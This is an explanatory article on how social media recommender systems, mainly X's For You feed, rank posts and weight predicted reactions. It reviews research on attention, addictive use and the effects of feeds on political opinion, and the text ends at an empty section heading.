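# How social media recommender algorithms steer attention and opinion, and whose agency they exercise

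## How a social media feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each person by predicting how that person will respond to them. Streaming services use recommender systems to suggest songs and films, online shops to suggest purchases, and social media companies to build the feed, the ordered list of posts that a user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces the technology back to the "collaborative filtering" systems of the 1990s and distinguishes it from search and content moderation. Unlike search, a recommender needs no query from the user, and it chooses among the posts that remain after moderation removes those that break a platform's rules.

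The simplest feed is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed ranks posts by the user's predicted response and usually mixes in posts from accounts the user does not follow. The predictions are based on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. In the code repository they named *the algorithm*, Twitter's engineers separated explicit signals, such as likes and replies, from implicit ones, such as profile visits and clicks. People give explicit signals on purpose but mostly leave implicit ones without thinking about it.

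In March 2023, Twitter (renamed X later that year) became the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in any detail. It has released new versions since, most recently in August 2026. Its "For You" feed is therefore the best example for following the process step by step.

### Finding candidates

A platform holds far too many posts to run a large prediction model on each of them every time somebody opens the app, so the first stage cuts the number down. X's documentation for its current code, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes two main sources of posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows, while Phoenix Retrieval looks for promising posts from other accounts. Together with some smaller sources, they yield a few thousand candidates, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code.

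Phoenix Retrieval finds posts by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. One neural network turns the user's features and engagement history into a vector, and a second turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, suppose vectors had only two numbers and the user's was (0.9, 0.1). A post at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and a post at (0.2, 0.9) would score 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27, so the system would rank the first post above the second. Real vectors are much longer, with 256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X released in May 2026.

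Training sets these numbers by adjusting the vectors over many recorded reactions until users' vectors are close to those of the kinds of posts they engaged with. Suppose a woman who has never mentioned beekeeping pauses over three videos of hives. Other people who paused over those videos also tended to pause over posts about wild flowers and garden design. Her vector moves towards the vectors for those posts, and posts about garden design start to appear among her candidates. This is an inferred interest, the system's estimate of what a person will respond to, computed from behaviour rather than from anything the person declared. The calculation is the same whether she is a keen gardener or is afraid of bees.

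As Stray and colleagues point out, most recommender algorithms work by finding patterns across users, so their estimates about any one user depend heavily on what strangers did. JOPR found that X combines a lasting vector for each user with recent activity, so a change of habits shifts the pool of candidate posts but doesn't erase the influence of earlier behavior.

### Predicting the reactions

Before ranking, the system drops duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, the viewer's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts with muted words, and posts that are too old. For each remaining post, the ranking model then estimates the probability of each possible reaction from the viewer. X's May documentation lists fifteen reactions, from a like or a reply to a block or a report. JOPR counts about sixty outputs in the August code, including how many seconds the viewer will spend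 on the post.

The model is a transformer, the design behind large language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model released by its sister company xAI. X's ranking model predicts a person's next reactions from the sequence of their past actions, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *x-algo*, a hobbyist's close reading of the May code, concludes that the ranker works from identifiers for the post, author and viewer, together with the history of who reacted to what, and never processes the post's text. Separate Grok models read posts and label them for topic, quality and spam.

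The model scores each candidate post independently of the others, so X can store the scores and reuse them for three minutes. This is why a quick refresh often brings back much the same feed.

### Turning predictions into one score

A list of probabilities does not yet give an order. To get one, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

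where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the weight of that reaction. Such a sum is the usual form of a ranking objective, the quantity a recommender system is built to make as large as possible. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful line through the middle of the formula. The probabilities are forecasts, and better data can improve them. The weights are a judgement about how much each reaction is worth, and people at the platform make that judgement.

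The weights Twitter published in 2023 show how much hangs on it. Li and Gao give 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the same figures under their names in the code. Take two posts competing for one user's attention:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with the 2023 weights |
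|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.1175 |
| Post B | 2% | 3% | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.415 |

Post B scores much higher than post A, although the user is only a fifth as likely to like it. Even post A gets more than half of its score from the small chance that the user will reply.

These numbers are out of date, because X published a new set on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) reported the new numbers in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, along with the reasoning in the code comments. The figure for viewing time comes from JOPR.

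| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sharing by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

If a reply has a weight of 5, post A scores 0.075 and post B scores 0.16. B still ranks first, as it would at any reply weight above 1.6.

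The weights in the table multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. It is therefore wrong to describe them as points that a post earns per action, as Social Media Today did, or to claim, as some have, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would barely affect a post's score. With that weight, a predicted chance of about 1 in 2,750 that the viewer would report post B would be enough to eliminate B's lead over A.

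Li and Gao focus on the formula's use of addition. Because it adds its terms with fixed weights, enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for few predicted replies. They argue that this favours unreliable sources. In their data, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility sites. They then rebuilt the 2023 algorithm as a simulation, calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights barely reduced the extra exposure of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold did reduce the extra exposure. This was a simulation, not a trial on real users, but it suggests that the arithmetic form of the objective can matter as much as its weights.

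### Reordering and final checks

The sum is not the last word. JOPR describes several adjustments that X applies afterwards, in a fixed order.

Posts whose predicted bad reactions outweigh the good ones go to the bottom. To give newcomers a chance, the system can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. It then reduces the scores of additional posts by the same author. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. Finally, the system spreads similar posts apart.

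Such rules can reverse the order that the sum produced. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for some original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. If post A comes from such a mutual contact and post B from a stranger, A scores 0.05 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.15 and B drops from 0.16 to 0.12, so A ranks first.

This stage keeps 50 posts, but only about 35 reach the screen, which leaves room for a final visibility check to remove posts labelled as spam, violent and so on. X applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can be shown to its author's followers but removed from everyone else's recommendations. The system adds advertisements last, and may reorder ordinary posts so that no advertisement appears next to something unsuitable.

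### How today's feed becomes tomorrow's training data

Each feed also produces training data. The system records whether the user reacts to a post or scrolls past it, and that record goes into the next round of training. The updated model then chooses the next feed, which produces more data.

The records are lopsided because people can only react to what they see. If the model wrongly predicts that someone isn't interested in long history essays, the feed will show very few of them and collect very few reactions, leaving little evidence to correct the error. The lift for little-seen posts is partly a remedy for this, since it gathers information about posts that would otherwise rank too low to be seen. According to Antipov, X also counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, so a group that opens a post from a shared link to report it should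 have little effect on the post's ranking.

This is why the code only partly explains what the feed shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, argues that training data matter much more than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the patterns of behaviour are in the data.

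A 2026 study of X in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gives an example of the loop. Co-author Ziv Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the team investigated why the feed shows people posts at odds with their values. According to a Hindi report on the study by the Indian news site ABP Live, the 715 American users tended to like posts they agreed with and reply to posts they strongly disagreed with. Because replies weigh more than likes, objecting to a post brought more posts like it, which drew more objections. The August cut in the reply weight should weaken this loop, but a reply still has ten times the weight of a like. The finding also raises a problem for Li and Gao's proposed rule, which treats a predicted reply as a sign of thoughtful engagement, because many of the replies in the study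 were quarrels. There is a broader dispute over whether any kind of engagement fairly measures what people want.

### What the platforms run now

X has changed its system most visibly. Its 2023 ranker used several thousand features, many designed by hand. A large update in 2025 brought Grok into moderation, labelling and ranking, and the version released in January 2026 made the Grok-based transformer the central component. X now states in its documentation that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. People still set the weights, the reduction in score for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and the limits on repeated authors in a configuration file. Elon Musk, X's owner, has called the feed "purely AI" driven, as Social Media Today reported, but that is fair only for the predictions.

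Outsiders can check only part of how X chooses posts. For *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced about 615,000 lines of the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline. They found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. Most of the logic that filters and ranks posts was among the hardest parts to inspect, and Grok made it harder because its prompts and internal parameters stayed hidden. The August 2026 release fills some of these gaps with the weights, the visibility rules and the code that trains the model. For experiments, it provides synthetic data and scaled-down models rather than real users' records. Bekavac and Mayer also note that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

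Any description of X's algorithm also goes out of date quickly. In October 2026 Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model that finds posts people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*.

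Meta describes how its ranking systems work but does not publish their weights. Its *Ranking and content* explains that Facebook first gathers all the posts a user could see from friends, Pages and Groups, leaving out those that break its rules. It then uses thousands of signals to predict which posts the user will find most interesting. Some signals come directly from likes, shares and comments, and Facebook infers others from what people do. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that the company is merging language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

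YouTube and TikTok have described the same general design in less detail. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes a two-stage system in which one network picked hundreds of videos from millions and a second ranked them by expected watch time. YouTube has since said that it also uses likes, dislikes, shares and answers to satisfaction surveys. *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020) lists interactions, video information and device settings as the main inputs, and gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong signal. All of these accounts are old by the standards of the industry. None of them lists the weights, so a calculation like the one for posts A and B is possible only for X.

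### The chronological feed as a yardstick

Any claim that an algorithm promotes something needs a stated baseline, usually the chronological feed. Amplification means showing a post, or a kind of post, more often than that baseline would. If political posts fill 20% of a user's chronological feed and 30% of the algorithmic one, the algorithm amplifies them by 50%.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election to compare the For You feed with the Following feed, which was then chronological. For You amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts and by −4.0% for right-leaning accounts, which is indistinguishable from no effect, a difference that an average over all users would have hidden.

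The chronological feed is a convenient baseline, and European law helps to keep it available. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling, and a chronological feed is the obvious way to comply. But this baseline is not neutral, because an account that posts fifty times a day takes up fifty times as much space as one that posts once. Comparing it with the For You feed also mixes two differences, because For You both reorders posts and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Any measured amplification may come from either.

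X's Following feed may no longer be chronological. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a press report that X now sorts it with Grok. Anyone using the feed as a baseline today first has to check that posts still appear newest first.

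## What it means to steer attention, and how much of people's time the feed directs

To pay attention is to select some things over others for thought and action. A woman at a concert can follow the drums and let the guitar solo fade into the background, or she can miss both because she is planning a friend's birthday. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl, in *The Ethics of Attention*, describes attention as a ranking in which some of the sights, sounds, feelings and thoughts in a person's mind have priority over others. Part of the ranking comes from salience, the pull something has on a person whether or not they want to attend to it, as when a phone beeps during the solo. The rest comes from the person's own intentions and choices.

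A social media feed involves two rankings. The recommender system ranks posts, and the user's mind ranks its own contents, which may have little to do with the screen, as when someone scrolls past the top post while thinking about dinner. Steering attention means changing the ranking in the mind, and an app can do this in four ways.

Capturing attention means drawing it to something it was not on, as a startling post or a notification does. Holding attention means keeping it from moving elsewhere, which is the purpose of autoplay and endless scroll. Directing attention means determining what a person attends to in the time they spend. For example, two people may each spend half an hour on a feed, one full of football and the other full of war. Training attention means changing what a person will turn to later, usually by building a habit.

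These divisions are easier to judge in something older and simpler than a feed, such as a newspaper front page. The front page mostly directs attention, because editors choose the few events readers will think about. Its large headlines also capture some attention. It doesn't hold readers for long because they soon reach the end, though a paper that comes every morning can train them to want one every day.

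A slot machine, by contrast, hardly directs attention, since one spin is much like another, but it is very good at holding and training it. Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, find the slot machine's technique in *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's bestselling guide for app designers. Eyal's method starts with a trigger, such as a notification, that brings the user to the app. The user does something easy, like opening a message, and gets a reward that varies: a burst of likes one time, a picture of an acquaintance's cat the next. Then the user adds something, perhaps a photo, which makes another visit more likely. Eyal compares the variable reward to slot machines and lotteries. His method covers capturing, holding and training attention but not directing it, so it would work as well for an app about birdwatching as for one about politics.

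A friend who says "you should read this" is mainly directing our attention. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) calls recommender systems "attention-allocation engines" and compares them with friends, whose advice helps because they know us well and we can understand why they gave it. A recommender system draws on far more of a user's behaviour than any friend has seen, but it rarely gives a reason the user could evaluate.

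Directing, capturing and holding attention can each occur almost without the others, although a single post may combine them. An insulting reply captures attention and can hold it through an hour of arguing. These distinctions also help separate the recommender system from the rest of the app. Ranking directs attention, and when it favours gripping posts it also captures and holds it. But a platform could keep its notifications, autoplay and endless scroll even if its feed were chronological. Castro and Pham rely on such features when they compare social media with talk radio, which also gathers a loyal audience for advertisers. A listener can turn the radio off, whereas a phone keeps sending notifications and many people need it for work.

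### How much time the ranking adds

*Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, cites an average of more than two hours a day on social media for over 5 billion users, or roughly one waking day a week. In one sense, the recommender system directs every minute a person spends in an algorithmic feed, because it picked and ordered the posts. But to find out how many minutes it adds, researchers have to switch the ranking off and see whether people spend less time there.

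Academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election, and engagement fell. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested switching users both to and from the algorithm on X for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching chronological-feed users to the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Switching algorithm users to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The margins of error overlap, so the two effects may be the same size.

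In an experiment on X in 2023, 79% of the people who were moved off the algorithmic feed said at the end that they used X at least as much as before, against 81% of those who kept it. Much of what keeps people on X must therefore be something other than the ranking, such as the accounts they follow, the news or habit. However, these answers don't measure minutes of use, and moving a few thousand people to another feed cannot show what would happen if everyone moved and users stopped writing posts to suit the algorithm. X in 2023 may also be a poor guide to newer feeds. Allcott and colleagues think personalised short-video feeds may be among the most engaging designs on social media.

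### Time that people would not have chosen in advance

People are glad to spend much of the time that ranking does not explain. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) set out to measure the part they are not glad to spend, using the experiment that the later brief draws on. They define addiction as habit formation, where use today increases demand for use tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

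In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Each participant installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded screen time. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If the payment had been the only reason to cut back, use should have returned to normal as soon as it ended.

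To test for self-control problems, researchers let a separately drawn random group set daily limits on their own apps. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. Setting limits was optional and earned no reward, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

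The 22 minutes are only the direct effect. Time lost to weak self-control also strengthens the habit, and Allcott and colleagues estimate that this brings the total to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use of the six apps. Their model is more elaborate, but a simple sum shows how habit can more than double the direct effect. If each extra minute of daily use eventually creates demand for another 0.54 of a minute (a figure chosen to match their estimate), the 22 minutes grow to 22 + 11.9 + 6.4 + …, which is 22 ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 48.

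That 31% is the share of use due to self-control problems, not to algorithms, and the experiment did not change how any feed was ranked. It also includes time in web browsers, which few people would call social media. It is an average, and participants varied widely. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%, and about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

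The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective than they would be as a hard-to-find menu option. Other weaknesses suggest that the estimate is too low. It rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population, and the model leaves out the effect of one person's use on another's.

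People can overuse an app and still get a lot out of it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American users. They cite estimates of users' gains from a single platform that range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

### Platforms that their own users would rather not have

The usual way to value a free platform is to find out how much money a person would demand to leave it while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that this method misleads when a platform makes life worse for people who are not on it.

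Suppose a student would rate her life at 0 if nobody at her university used TikTok. If everyone uses it, including her, she rates her life at −20 because it takes up her evenings. If everyone uses it except her, she rates her life at −70 because she misses the jokes and the plans. Quitting on her own would lower her rating by 50 points, so a researcher using the standard measure would record TikTok as worth 50 points to her, even though she would be 20 points better off if TikTok did not exist.

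Bursztyn and colleagues looked for this pattern in experiments that gave college students real incentives to answer truthfully about TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, both platforms made the students better off. When the economists also counted the effects on people who stay off a platform, the result was negative. They call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer that it not exist.

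People can be caught in such a trap without being weak-willed. The student is already making the best choice open to her, so a time limit on her phone would not help, but an agreement with other students might. Allcott and colleagues cite Wait Until 8th, an American campaign in which parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. A pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

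The two problems can make each other worse, since one person's overuse makes a platform harder for friends to leave. But college students may have more to lose than most people from being left out. The finding also concerns whole platforms rather than how they rank posts, so an Instagram with a chronological feed might trap its users just as much.

### The ethics of the attention economy

Economic talk about attention goes back to Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate. In 1971, as Schuster and Lazar recount in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Simon noted that a wealth of information makes attention scarce. Taking in information uses attention, and a person can attend to only so much at a time. As information multiplies, more of it competes for the same attention, so something has to select what gets it. The argument assumes only that attention is limited at any one time,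 not that it runs down with use. It leaves open who should select and by what standard, so it supports the case for recommender systems as well as the case against them.

In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) treat attention as a common good that companies over-exploit, much as fishing fleets can empty a sea. They propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges a business for the harm it does to others. The tax fits the collective trap, where one person's use harms another, more naturally than it fits self-control problems, which mainly harm the user's own future self.

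Watzl's concern is with what people ought to attend to. Philosophers have a large literature on what people ought to believe, and Watzl argues that attention deserves one too:

1. Attention explains roughly as much about a person's mind and behaviour as belief does.
2. If so, questions about how people ought to attend matter at least as much as questions about what they ought to believe.
3. Therefore, questions about how people ought to attend matter at least that much.

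To support the first premise, Watzl cites research on the role of attention in perception, memory, decisions and self-control. One objection to the second is that people often can't help what grabs their attention, so it makes no sense to tell them what should. Watzl answers that we judge whether emotions are fitting without assuming that people choose them. One of Watzl's examples is an employer with an unconscious prejudice who dwells on the weak parts of some candidates' CVs and the strong parts of others'. Such an employer can attend badly even without misreading anything in the CVs.

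By the same reasoning, a feed of only true posts could still leave a user attending to the wrong things. But Watzl's norms apply to the person who attends. Anyone who blames the platform must also hold that it is wrong to lead others to attend badly, and have some view of what those users should have attended to.

Castro and Pham define the attention economy by two trades: users give attention in exchange for a service, and companies auction that attention to advertisers. They apply a test from the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market noxious when it is toxic to important human values. A market can fail the test by harming individuals, harming society, depending on people's weakened ability to choose rationally, or exploiting needs that leave them unable to refuse. Doing badly enough on any one of these criteria can make a market noxious, and Castro and Pham hold that the attention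 economy does badly on all four.

As evidence of harm to individuals, Castro and Pham (2020) cited a rise in teenage depression that began around 2011, as smartphones spread, along with correlations and a few trials. Later trials also found harm, but the effects are small. Allcott and colleagues report that four weeks off Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and that a five-week break from Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05. These results are hard to reconcile with the "extreme harm" Castro and Pham describe, although an average can hide people who suffer badly, and these trials provide little evidence about children. As for harm to society, Castro and Pham blamed new media for polarization, but Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no significant effect on affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing political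 side.

The charge that social media weakens people's choice has held up better. Castro and Pham quoted Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, who said that the company's founders knew they were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". The self-control experiment has since measured the effect, though only for some users. To show that people need social media too much to refuse it, Castro and Pham observed that nearly all American 12th-graders used it by 2015 and that adults increasingly needed it for work and for social events such as weddings. The collective trap study comes close to testing that claim directly, at least among students. How badly a market must score to count as noxious is still a matter of judgement.

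Castro and Pham propose warnings about excessive screen time, modeled on those on cigarette packets, or an industry board that rates apps for it. These remedies are milder than their diagnosis, since neither would stop companies from selling attention to advertisers, a business model that Castro and Pham trace to the *New York Sun* in the 1830s.

### What a good book does

Holding attention is not wrong in itself, which answers much of the criticism of feeds. If it were, writing well would be wrong too, because every good book holds attention. A novelist is delighted to hear that a reader missed her train stop because she was absorbed in the book.

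The reply refutes any argument based on hours alone, and it also undermines some of the differences critics cite. Unlike a printed page, a feed adapts to each person, but so does a good teacher. Advertising pays for most feeds, but it also pays for a lot of good journalism.

A better way to tell the cases apart is to ask what people would choose beforehand. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is merely engaging if people enjoy it and would happily allow themselves more. Few people halfway through a good novel want a device that limits them to twenty minutes, whereas most of those who could lock their apps did so. Brown makes a similar point using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people also have desires about which of their desires to act on. A novel reader usually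 wants to be a person who reads novels, but someone on their fortieth video of the night may not want to be watching videos at all.

How much people lose by stopping also matters. A student who gives up Instagram may no longer get invitations, which is a bigger loss than missing the end of a novel.

Either test can give different results for the same medium, depending on the person and the occasion. A feed passes the test of advance choice if its user is content with the time she spends on it, and a thriller fails if its reader regrets staying up late to read it. The test is less useful for adolescents, who, as Allcott and colleagues point out, may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

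Courts, however, have to judge how a platform is designed rather than how someone spent a particular evening. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The test of advance choice is easy to apply to a feature like autoplay, by asking people in the morning whether they want it that night. Ranking is harder to test because few users know what the alternative would be like. X does let people choose between two feeds, and 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the algorithmic one when the experiment began. But that feed was the default, so we can't tell from this figure how many of them would have chosen it.

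## What experiments show about feeds and political opinion

A feed can show someone a lot of political content without changing their opinions. To test whether it does change them, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them afterwards. The surveys measure at least five things that people often conflate in public debate.

Issue priorities are the problems a person considers most important, such as inflation or health care. Views on current events are opinions about news such as a war or a criminal investigation. Party identity is the party a person feels they belong to, if any. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing side, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Beliefs about what others think include a Democrat's guess at how much Republicans dislike Democrats, which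 may be very wrong.

People's political priorities, party loyalty and feelings about the other party can each change without the others. A lifelong Democrat might decide that immigration is the country's most urgent problem, yet stay a Democrat and feel no differently about Republicans. So finding that a feed had no effect on polarization does not rule out an effect on people's priorities.

### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

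The 2020 trial that moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds measured opinions as well as engagement. It was part of a larger project by Meta and outside academics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared a random group that spent three months on those feeds with a group that kept the usual algorithm.

The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. On both platforms, it contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization (how far apart the two sides stand on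 policy), political knowledge or turnout.

Other trials in the same project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced how much political news people saw but not their polarization. Removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization or on how people viewed the candidates, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

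Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. The change to people's feeds might have been too brief, the platforms had already been around for a long time, and people also get political information elsewhere.

Researchers also dispute what the trial compared. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the trial. Meta intended these "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial.

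The emergency measures could account for much of one finding. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 such posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length contained about 59. If the measures had cut these posts by 24% throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the exact dates of most of the changes are not public.

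The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the two groups' attitudes did not differ even though their feeds still differed in many ways. But the control group spent part of the trial on an unusually cautious algorithm, so the result can't show that the usual algorithm was harmless. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about them. Iyer notes that Wagner considered the studies rigorous, but Wagner also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

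### Turning the algorithm on at X

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment on X without the platform's cooperation because users could switch feeds themselves. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each to a feed at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

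The researchers compared people who turned the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who turned it off with people who kept it on. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive figures are shifts towards positions the researchers classed as conservative.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Issue priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
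| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party identity and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off are. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly in a single direction.

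Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The shares with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 40.9% and 33.4%. These are selected questions, so the combined index in the fourth row is a better guide to the overall effect.

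The experiment's positive results all come from the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. They had all chosen that feed over X's default. On average they were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to have a college degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. The shift also seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

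### How big is 0.12 standard deviations?

A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. Suppose that opinions on the combined index follow a bell curve, and that 100 users are ranked from most liberal to most conservative. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle past about five people, to the 55th percentile. If half of the control group agreed with a conservative statement, about 55% of the people who turned the algorithm on would agree with it.

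The two groups would still look much alike. If one person were picked at random from each, the person from the algorithm group would be the more conservative about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The estimate is also fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. At the low end, the algorithm would move only two people in 100 across the middle of the line, and at the high end, eight.

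Such a change could matter across millions of users, especially where opinion is evenly divided, even though no single user would notice it. Party identity did not move, so the change is not evidence of a five-point swing in votes.

### The political tilt of X's feed

The shift to the right matches what the algorithm showed people. Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and 784 did so in the first survey. The researchers then used a language model to label the posts by political leaning and account type.

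Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3.1% more likely. Posts by political activists appeared 27.4% more often in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organisations appeared 58.1% less often.

These figures measure amplification, not the share of conservative posts in the feed. About 17% of the posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative and 33% were liberal, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm shifted a mostly liberal selection of political posts somewhat to the right.

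*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't fully explain the tilt. The feed might have favoured conservative posts because they drew more reactions. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the system favoured posts that were already popular. But the experiment does not separate the effect of popularity from that of any deliberate choice. X has also replaced its ranking model since 2023, so these measurements may not describe its current feed.

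### Why turning the algorithm off changed so little

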